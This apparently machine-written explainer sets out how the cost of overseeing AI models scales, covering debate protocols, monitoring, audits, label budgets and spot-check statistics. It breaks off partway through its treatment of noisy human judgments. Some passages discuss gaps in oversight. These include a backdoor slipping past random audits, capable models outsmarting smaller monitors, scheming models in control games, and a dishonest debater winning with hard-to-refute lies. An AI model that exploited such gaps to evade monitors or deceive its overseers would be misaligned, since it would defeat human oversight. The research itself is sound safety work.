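# How the cost of overseeing an AI model grows with the size of the model

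## What does an overseer cost, and what is that cost measured against?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with judging an AI system's work when direct human checking is too hard or too expensive. The overseer is the person or model that judges the work, and the overseen model is the one that produced it. Developers need these judgments during training, when the model learns from them, and during use, when somebody has to decide whether to allow an action. Judging takes time and money in both cases, and the overseen models keep growing. How fast the cost rises as they grow depends on how one measures cost and growth.

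When a model is asked to add a feature to a program, it might write code, run tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and submit a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval. A reviewer must then decide whether the change works and whether it does harm, such as by opening a security hole. The reviewer can read the new lines, the code around them, the tests the model added and the full record of what the model did.

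One such change, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), added just over a million lines in 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, ran up to 64 copies of an Anthropic model at once to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 35 days to read them all. Sumner read a lot of the code, but not all of it. Two more copies of the model, instructed to find faults, reviewed every line, and Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies. A test suite with over a million checks also ran on the whole program. The team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and broke after it.

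Researchers have proposed several methods for making judgments of this kind cheaper or better. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In recursive oversight, a model assists the overseer, and people oversee that assistant in the same way. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) outlines a version in which the assistant writes critiques of the work under review. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model ends up more accurate than those labels. In monitoring, one model reads another's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. Sumner's reviewing copies come close to this. The more elaborate protocols are still mostly confined to research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits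 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that they know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

### Four costs

Theorists usually count human-judgment queries, which are questions put to a human judge. They treat the judge as a black box, or "oracle", and count every question equally, so "Is this million-line change safe to merge?" is one query.

The number of queries doesn't determine the human hours, since one query may take ten seconds or a month. Sumner spent about three hours talking through a translation guide with the model before any code existed, then spent most of the 11 days watching the work and correcting the process.

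Overseer compute is the processing that an AI overseer uses. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives prices for one such overseer, a team of models that reviews pull requests but leaves approval to a human. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average, with larger changes costing more.

The overseen model may also have to do extra work so that someone can check it. A debater, for example, has to produce arguments and rebuttals as well as the answer. In the Bun case, the model wrote the translation guide and a long table of rules for handling memory, and the reviewing copies then checked each file against both. Sumner puts the token bill at around $165,000, but that figure excludes his own hours and combines writing with reviewing, so we can't tell from it how much the oversight alone cost.

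A method can lower one of these costs by raising another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares methods by this trade-off. In debate, a person judges competing explanations, whereas in recursive reward modelling (a form of recursive oversight), trained evaluators make parts of the judgment. Evidence from software is mixed on how well machine effort can replace human effort. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the automated reviewer was running, so the compute did produce more feedback, but it is less clear whether it saved people time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. That is a correlation, and the teams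 with the worst backlogs may simply have turned to AI review first. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also suggests that AI effort is a limited substitute for human effort. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two in producing software. At zero, they would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At 0.25, a shortage of people still limits how much a large supply of cheap AI effort can add.

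### Growth rates and big O notation

Big O notation describes how fast a cost grows with some quantity n, ignoring constant factors. A cost f(n) is O(g(n)) if, for some constant C, f(n) ≤ C × g(n) for all sufficiently large n. The table shows four common growth rates, with C set to 1, logarithms in base 2, and values rounded.

| Growth rate | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Example from code review |
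|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, O(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Auditing a fixed number of changes, however many there are |
| Logarithmic, O(log n) | 3 | 10 | 20 | Finding the change that broke a program by testing the midpoint of its history, then the midpoint of the half that remains, and so on |
| Linear, O(n) | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Reading every line |
| Quadratic, O(n²) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | Checking every pair of files for conflicts |

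Big O notation omits constant factors, which can matter more than the growth rate at any size that occurs in practice. For example, a method that takes 1,000 × log₂ n minutes is slower than one that takes n minutes until n passes about 13,700. Big O is also only an upper bound, so an amount of work that never grows still counts as O(n²). Many theorems bound the worst case, and typical cases may take much less work. The notation also doesn't specify the unit, so the same procedure can need a constant number of queries while the hours it takes grow linearly with n.

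The cost of oversight can stay constant as the amount of work grows, as it does with the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. An independent auditor picks pieces of AI research work and questions the people responsible, to see whether they understand what their models produced. If a fraction f of all the work would fail an audit, and auditors choose at random, then k audits catch at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For f = 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance; for f = 5%, it takes 90. The total amount of work does not appear in the formula, so a laboratory that produces a thousand times as much needs no more audits. The audits give evidence about whether understanding has slipped broadly, but they don't show whether any particular unaudited piece is sound. If one change in a million hides a backdoor, 90 random audits have a 0.009% chance of picking it.

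### What the cost grows with

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, N, the adjustable values that training sets. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, N largely fixes the price of running it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the number of operations needed to process one token (a word or piece of a word) as roughly

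C_forward ≈ 2N + 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model

where n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx the number of tokens in the context and d_model the width of the model's internal representation. The 2 in front of N stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. Dropping the second term, each training token then costs about 6N operations, and training on D tokens costs

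C ≈ 6ND.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a million-line change at ten tokens per line. Writing it takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. An overseer with 10 billion parameters can read the change once with a tenth as many. Training the larger model on two trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10^24 operations, 600,000 times as many as writing the change.

The approximation is weakest for long contexts and small models, and both matter for oversight. The second term was small for the models of 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, ignores the attention operation because it typically used less than 10% of the compute. But for the usual transformer shape, the ratio of the second term to the first is n_ctx / (12 × d_model). With a width (d_model) of 10,000, a context (n_ctx) of 120,000 tokens doubles the compute per token, and an overseer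 that reads the full record of a long task can easily need that much context. For small overseers, the problem is that N leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), ignoring them biases estimates for small models.

Mixture-of-experts models also use less compute per token than a dense model of the same total size, because they route each token through only a few of their sub-networks. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total but only about 13 billion active for any one token. The 2N rule applies to the active parameters of such a model.

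Training compute grows faster than parameter count, because larger models need more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, so its training compute rises about fortyfold. A "linear" oversight cost would therefore rise eightfold if it is linear in parameters, but about fortyfold if it is linear in training compute.

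The number of actions can grow without any change in the model, since a developer can run more copies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. The length of each task is a separate quantity, which researchers measure in lines, reasoning steps or the time a skilled person would need. The number of actions and the length of each task often rise together. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta in which lines per change rose 106% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer now sends about three times as many lines to review.

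Capability is the hardest of these quantities to measure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between unequal players and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. Its framework gives the probability that the overseer succeeds. Converting that probability into a cost requires working out what it would take to raise the overseer's rating.

A bound in one of these quantities can't be converted to another without an assumption that links them. Most theorems on debate and related protocols relate the number of human judgments or computing steps to the length or structure of a task, and don't include the model's parameter count.

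### The per-action budget

The literature contains two views of why oversight is hard. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which framed the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Six years later, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills.

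In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that scarcity is a more central problem than the one people tend to picture, in which a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no human could ever grasp. Shlegeris thinks a person could typically understand any given action after enough investigation, but there are a great many actions and the investigation takes far too long. A developer therefore has to set a per-action budget, the most human time or compute that can go into checking one action. This budget determines which subtleties the overseer will catch, and it will be far smaller than the budget of the whole project. The distinction between scarcity and incomprehensibility disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, because an action that would take more than the entire project budget to check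 is in effect beyond understanding. However, Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early models that are not much smarter than people. If such a model took a dangerous action, scrutiny by the whole project would probably catch it, but one reviewer with twenty minutes might well miss it.

In the discussion under the post, Shlegeris explains that "understand" here only requires the overseer to know how good the submitted answer is, not what the best answer is. For example, the reviewer of a pull request does not have to be able to write a better one.

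Experience in software since then mostly supports this view. Bodkin and colleagues think that AI may produce too much output for humans to oversee long before that output becomes too hard for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line, although cleaner code would also draw fewer comments. The argument is weakest where it assumes that reviewers understand more when they have more time. Shlegeris offers no measurements of this and asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources devoted to it, for instance when auditing code for backdoors. The assumption also becomes less safe as models become more capable relative to their reviewers.

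With a fixed pool of reviewers, the review budget for each action shrinks as actions multiply. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, so the same reviewing hours would leave less than a tenth as much time for each merge. But the budget need not be equal for every action. According to notes the programmer Simon Willison published in July 2026, the team behind Anthropic's coding tool still reviews critical changes by hand and relies more and more on automated review for the outer layers of the product. In training, if larger models learn from fewer examples, as Shlegeris suggests they might, developers could collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

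Oversight of adequate quality can still fail if there is too little of it or it comes too late. Shlegeris calls the first a throughput problem, where the budget cannot cover enough judgments, and the second a latency problem. More reviewers, or more copies of an AI reviewer, raise throughput but do not shorten a single review. At its peak, the model in the Bun project wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so it would write another 26,000 lines during a 20-minute review. The agents can wait, which wastes their speed, or they can build on code that may have to be removed. Late labels also make training less effective when the model keeps learning as the labels come in. Low throughput eventually causes latency too, because work queues up. Houck says that at Meta the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting.

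## Which growth rates keep oversight affordable?

Let N be the size of the overseen model. Since the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to N, an action of a fixed length costs k × N for some constant k. Suppose that checking the action costs c × N^a, where a is the cost exponent. The oversight share, which is the cost of oversight divided by the cost of running the overseen model, is then

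oversight share = (c × N^a) / (k × N) = (c / k) × N^(a − 1).

If a is less than 1, the share shrinks as the model grows. If a is 1, the share stays at c / k for every model size. If a is greater than 1, the share rises without limit, and checking eventually costs more than the work itself. The table uses hypothetical figures to show how the share changes when it starts at 1% and N grows 10,000-fold.

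| Cost exponent a | Cost of one check | Oversight share | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls 10,000-fold | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | Rises 100-fold | Falls 100-fold | 0.01% |
| 1 | Rises 10,000-fold | Unchanged | 1% |
| 1.2 | Rises about 63,000-fold | Rises about 6.3-fold | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | Rises 1,000,000-fold | Rises 100-fold | 100% |

An exponent above 1 can be harmless for a long time. At a = 1.2, a starting share of 1% reaches 100% only after N has grown ten-billion-fold, but a starting share of 20% passes 100% within the 10,000-fold growth in the table.

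The threshold also depends on what one compares the cost with. Training compute grows faster than N, roughly as N^1.8 according to figures from Kaplan and colleagues. If the total cost of oversight during training grew as N^1.2, it would become a smaller share of the training cost as models grew.

The threshold is stricter for human hours, because the number of reviewers doesn't automatically grow with the model. A fixed team can keep checking every action only if the hours per check stay constant, which means a = 0. If the hours per check grew with a = 0.5, the team would need 100 times as many hours, even though the share of compute in the table falls 100-fold at that rate. A developer that earns more from larger models can hire more reviewers, at least until qualified people run out.

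### Constants can outweigh exponents

Suppose one method of checking a model of size N costs 1,000 × √N and another costs 0.1 × N. The two costs are equal when √N = 10,000, so the square-root method is cheaper only once N passes 100 million. At N = 1 million it costs ten times as much as the linear method, and at N = 1 trillion it costs a hundredth as much.

The method with the lower exponent is the better choice only when N is above 100 million. That is a tiny number of parameters by today's standards, so this method is much better if N counts parameters. The linear method is better if N counts the lines in a code change, since even the rewrite of Bun was only a million lines.

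In general, costs of c₁ × N^a and c₂ × N^b, with a smaller than b, cross at

N = (c₁ / c₂)^(1 / (b − a)).

The crossing point rises very quickly as the exponents get closer. If the first method's cost grew as N^0.9 instead of √N, the method would not become cheaper than the second until N reached 10^40. Exponents that close are also hard to tell apart in an experiment, because costs that grow as N^0.9 and as N diverge by only about 26% over a tenfold range of model sizes.

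### Spot checks and the number of actions

A developer that checks every action pays twice as much for oversight when the number of actions doubles. The running cost doubles too, so oversight's share of spending is unchanged, but someone still has to supply the extra checks. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most major developers, grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. Usage may grow much further. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models.

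Spot-checking a random 1% of actions costs a hundredth as much as checking all of them. This lowers the constant c but doesn't change the exponent, unless the developer checks a smaller fraction of actions as the model grows.

How small the fraction can get depends on what the developer wants to be sure of. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose look for failures that affect a sizeable fraction of all the work, so a fixed number of audits is enough however much work there is. But a developer may instead tolerate only a fixed number of failures. For example, ten backdoors a year in a bank's software would be just as bad if the bank made a hundred times as many code changes.

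If failures occur at a rate p, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n, as with the audits. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3 / p, so a reviewer needs about 3 / p clean checks to be 95% confident that the rate is below p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it limits how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has suffered it. If a developer tolerates F failures among M actions, the tolerated rate is F / M, and the number of checks is

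n ≈ 3M / F.

If ten failures are tolerable in a million actions, the reviewer must check about 300,000 actions and find no failures. If ten are tolerable in 100 million, the reviewer must check about 30 million. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of actions, so the share that must be checked stays at about 30%. The exact share is about 26%, because the rule slightly overstates the number when the sample is a large part of the whole. To rule out a single failure with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to check 95% of all the actions. These figures assume that a check never misses a failure. A reviewer who catches only half of the failures needs twice as many checks.

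In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial way around this. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. Most of these probabilities are very small, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. After a transformation, the ten highest fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and the researchers extend that line to the number of queries in deployment. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

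With this forecasting method, the number of tests doesn't have to grow with the number of actions, at least across the range studied. But an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is a much weaker assurance than a 95% bound. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and that assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model. A forecast can inform the decision to release a model, but it won't stop any particular bad action afterwards.

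### Training costs and deployment costs

Oversight during training is a one-off cost, which the developer can spread over all later use of the model. Oversight of each action in deployment is a cost that recurs. If training takes L labels (judgments of the model's work) at a price of q each, the model then performs M actions, and checking one action in use costs v, then

oversight cost per action = (L × q) / M + v.

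For example, a million labels at $10 each cost $10 million, or a tenth of a cent per action over ten billion actions. A deployment check at one cent per action would cost $100 million over the same number of actions, and twice that if use doubled. The same distinction applies to computing costs in general. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that serving more users spreads the cost of training but not the cost of inference, or running the trained model.

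A developer with many users can therefore afford very expensive judgments in training, even if the cost of each rises steeply with N. Deployment checks would be much harder to afford if the cost of each rose as steeply.

The longer people keep using a model, the more use the training cost is spread over. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading versions on OpenRouter lose half their share of revenue within twelve weeks of their launch period, and that developers stop serving them after a median of about sixteen months. But the market was growing so fast that the median leading version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before, so developers may have more time to recover the cost of labels than the loss of share suggests. They may also be able to reuse labels for the next model, particularly if the labels record what people want rather than one model's mistakes.

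Good oversight during training can reduce the need for checks in deployment but not eliminate it, because deployment will include situations that training did not cover.

### Fewer and better labels

Shlegeris suggests in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that larger models may need fewer but more expensive labels. If the number of labels needed falls with model size N as N^(−b) and the cost of each label rises as N^d, the total cost scales as N^(d − b). With b = d = 0.5, a model 10,000 times larger would need a hundredth as many labels, each costing 100 times as much, so the total cost would stay the same.

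Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off on simple yes-or-no questions about language and science. They set notional prices of $1 for an accurate label and 10 cents for a weak one, which came from a model with half a billion parameters. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on weak labels first and accurate ones afterwards. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and $512, a mixture worked best, and from $1,024 upwards, buying only accurate labels did. After enough weak labels, the model learns little from more of them, so additional money is better spent on accurate ones.

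Mallen and Belrose also varied the size of the model being trained. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 1,024 accurate examples did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, whereas 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92% accuracy with ten examples. This is the pattern Shlegeris hoped for, but they call it weak evidence, since GPT-4o mini's result may be due to its earlier training or the way OpenAI's fine-tuning service works rather than its size.

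Later work also supports the value of high-quality labels, but gives less support to the idea that this value grows with N. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is about reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer and then supply judgments in their place. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to a small starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding carefully selected ones produced steady gains. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human part of the work over about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. This is good evidence that poor labels can be nearly worthless, but it doesn't show whether five-hour labels would be worth buying for a much larger model.

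Cheap labels can also reduce the number of good ones needed. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) learned from 500 original labels and then labelled more data. Training on the probe's labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The range was similar for all the model sizes tested, so the probe seems to reduce the number of original labels needed by a constant factor, without changing the exponent that describes how that number grows with model size.

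*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Shlegeris's by a different route. It considers comparisons in which the preferred answer is the best of several candidates. When human labels are scarce, it recommends choosing from a larger set of candidates, which makes each comparison more informative. When AI judges make labels cheap, it recommends smaller sets and more comparisons. Finding the best of $N$ candidates takes $N - 1$ comparisons, so choosing from 16 takes 15, and the human effort per label grows linearly with $N$. The paper instead gives a figure of about log₂ $N$, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament.

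There is probably no single best ratio of cheap to expensive labels. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) learn the split between correct answers and pairwise preferences from the data, and prove that their method makes the best use of a fixed budget as the amount of data grows. None of this work measures how many labels a very capable model needs in reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outcomes), the case Shlegeris asks about, so the value of b there is still a guess.

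### Does more compute buy better oversight?

If machines can do some of the judging, a developer can get more oversight by using more compute. In *The Sweet Lesson*, the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as they use more compute. The title refers to Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which says that general methods that exploit more compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise. One of Hoogland's examples is debate, since a longer and deeper debate should give developers more confidence that they are encouraging honesty. Another is AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold even if a model is working against its developers. A red team plays a game against a blue team, and a longer game gives a more reliable estimate of how likely a scheming model is to succeed.

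Hoogland adds that more compute helps only if the procedure would be safe with as much compute as it could use. Theorists can study this ideal limit, and experimenters can check whether real systems meet the theorists' assumptions.

In a comment on the post, a reader asked what was new about this, since the field already talks about "scalable" alignment. The reply was that scalable oversight means extending human-level oversight to systems beyond human level, which is not necessarily the same as using more compute to improve alignment. Methods such as debate often improve with compute, but researchers have tended to hope for this without saying so.

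An oversight method can improve with compute, as Hoogland asks, and still require too much of it. If a method's error rate is proportional to its compute to the power −0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much compute. A method can also improve only until the human judge can no longer follow the arguments, after which further rounds of debate may add nothing. To keep oversight affordable, the compute needed for a fixed quality of judgment must grow no faster than N, and the people involved must still be able to do the work the method requires of them.

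A commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* mentions a result in which researchers kept the model in training at one size and enlarged the reward model. The larger reward model's scores stayed closer to the true quality of the work, which made it harder to exploit. Finding the cost exponent would also require enlarging the model in training and measuring how much bigger the reward model had to become to stay as accurate.

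Researchers disagree about what that experiment would show. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk by Noam Brown and Stephen McAleer, Brown presents McAleer's case that safety methods must scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning. McAleer expects capable models to outsmart smaller monitors eventually. The proposed remedy is to train a grader against a second model that keeps trying to trick it, then use the grader in both training and deployment. This needs tasks with known correct answers, and the grader's skill may not carry over to other tasks. Brown himself thinks smaller models may be able to monitor larger ones because monitoring is an easier task. For monitors, *a* is probably close to 1 if McAleer is right, but could be well below 1 if Brown is. The talk gives arguments for both positions but no measurements.

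### The falling price of capability

The constant c can change over time even when the exponent does not, because a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The decline slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold per year at first to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

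Other estimates are much lower than Roodman's 13-fold annual decline, which is equivalent to 92% a year. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of AI of a fixed quality falls by 71% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no decline in the last six months. Much of the gap arises because Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas the other two estimate how list prices relate to capability across the models on sale. A developer shopping for a monitor can pick the cheapest one that is good enough, so Roodman's rate may be closer to the decline it would see, if benchmark scores are a fair guide to skill at checking. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but they cover too few of the cheapest models to rule one out.

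The oversight share depends on the price of the overseer relative to the overseen model. If both become cheaper at the same rate, the share does not change. Zhu observes that new models usually enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Suppose a developer replaces the overseen model with a better one at the same price, and keeps a monitor of fixed capability that initially cost 10% as much. After a year, the share would be about 0.8% at Roodman's rate, 3% at Zhang and colleagues' and 6% at Zhu's.

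That saving is available only if a monitor with last year's level of capability can still oversee this year's model. If the monitor has to improve too, the developer must keep buying models near the frontier, where prices have not fallen in the same way, and may even have to spend more per check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that progress on GPQA Diamond depended strongly on rising spending per test, although progress on a software benchmark and a mathematics benchmark depended on it much less.

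Cheaper AI also makes human oversight more expensive relative to the work being overseen. If an action costs $10 and a person's check of it costs $5, oversight costs 50% as much as the action. If the cost of the action falls 13-fold while wages stay the same, that figure rises to 650%. The check still costs $5, but the developer can now buy 13 times as many actions for the same money, and checking them all would take 13 times as many hours.

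## How many human judgments are needed when the whole argument can be written out?

Random spot checks are a poor way to find a single backdoor in a million-line change, because the reviewer has to check nearly every line. A reviewer who knew where to look would have to check only one line. In debate, training rewards a second model for finding a flaw in the work, and the human judge decides only whether that flaw is real. Theorists have worked out how many human judgments debate needs when a model can write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check.

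### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models by having them argue before a human judge. In their theoretical analysis, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the question. They then asked which yes-or-no questions this judge could decide if both models, here called Alice and Bob, argued as well as possible.

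Without help, the judge can decide the problems in the class P, which are those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If Alice can supply evidence, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. Letting Bob reply, and Alice answer the reply, extends the range further. Write q for the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the statements, and H for the judge's verdict. Alice can win if

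∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can win however Bob plays if she has an opening statement and, after each of his possible replies, a further statement, and so on until the judge decides in her favour. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with n, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is an example if the number of moves is limited.

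Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^200 and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 200 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and checks that Alice's counts added up along the way.

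But Alice has to know the right count to begin with. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. For n = 200, a computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years. Bob has the same problem, because he has to know which half is wrong to refute a false count. A dishonest debater may therefore win with a lie that takes more computing power to refute than the honest debater has. Irving and colleagues describe the results about complexity classes as analogies only, and treat whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question.

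### One transcript, one disputed step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed doubly-efficient protocols, in which the honest debater does a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation and the judge does far less. The honest debater must also be able to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The protocol treats human judgment as an oracle that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The work under review is a procedure of T steps, some of which query the oracle. For a code change, the procedure might query the oracle on whether each line is safe, given the code around it, and approve the change if every answer is yes. When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three stages.

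1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step. Wherever the procedure calls for a human judgment, Alice predicts the answer.
2. Bob names one step that is supposedly wrong, together with the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those results and checks the disputed step, asking a person if it involves a human judgment. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob does.

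If the change is safe, an honest Alice can write a transcript without errors, and any step Bob names will pass. If the change is unsafe but Alice claims it is safe, at least one step in the transcript must be wrong. An honest Bob can find that step by carrying out the same procedure and comparing the results. Extra computing power doesn't help the dishonest side, because it can't change whether a step is correct.

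For the million-line change, Alice would predict a million answers and a person would give one answer. Without Bob's help, a person checking the transcript would have to answer all one million questions.

The protocol uses cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and lets the participants question independent copies of the debaters. A developer can copy a language model debater by running the same model without the earlier messages in its context. Without cross-examination, the debaters can find the disputed step by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. Alice writes down the complete state of the computation at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. The judge must then read about log₂ T of these states, each as large as the memory S that the procedure uses.

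The table gives the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, where m is the length of one question to a human. The last row is for noisy human judgments, and its constant K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in people's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's time | Human-judgment queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
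| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(m log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination, noisy judgments | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + m log T) | O(K²) |

The debaters do only slightly more work than it takes to carry out the procedure once. The factor of log T comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript, since it takes about 20 bits to specify one step out of a million. The judge's time includes the same factor because the judge has to read the position of the step Bob named.

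Alice can also come up with the solution. She first writes the code change, then the transcript of a procedure for checking it, and the debate continues as before. The bounds are nearly the same, except that T is now the length of the checking procedure. This version is closer to how developers use models, since they rarely know the right answer in advance.

The human queries in these bounds are needed only during training. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but no person takes part, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. The theorems give the number of queries per debate, but not the number of debates training would take. If training took a million debates, even one query per debate would require a million human judgments.

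### How little can the judge read?

The judge must read more as T grows, even though the number of human queries can stay constant. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. In its model, the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the judge follows a fixed mechanical rule.

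They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is supposedly wrong. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means. Three more bits give Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge therefore has to read about 43 bits. For harder problems, where no small circuit computes the answer directly, the debaters can first hold an ordinary debate and then apply the same method to the judge's computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE. The result also covers PSPACE/poly, an extension of PSPACE in which the judge gets limited advice that depends only on the length of the input.

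The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^b different bits across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must be able to reach all n of them, so b must be at least log₂ n. Allowing the judge to choose at random and to be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

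A problem that depends on the whole input requires at least log₂ of the input's length in queries, or around 20 for a million bits. The paper gives 20 as the number required however complex the problem is, but the upper bound grows with the size of the judge's computation. For a computation of 10^18 gates, the bound is still only 63 bits, and doubling the computation adds just one bit.

These figures are numbers of bits read, whereas the constant in the 2023 protocol is the number of questions put to people. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as open problems how the count changes when the debate includes questions about human values, and whether it stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power.

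### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the 2023 protocol to an oracle that answers yes with some probability, as if each query went to a randomly chosen person. Alice must now predict this probability at every step. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might predict that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in one study.

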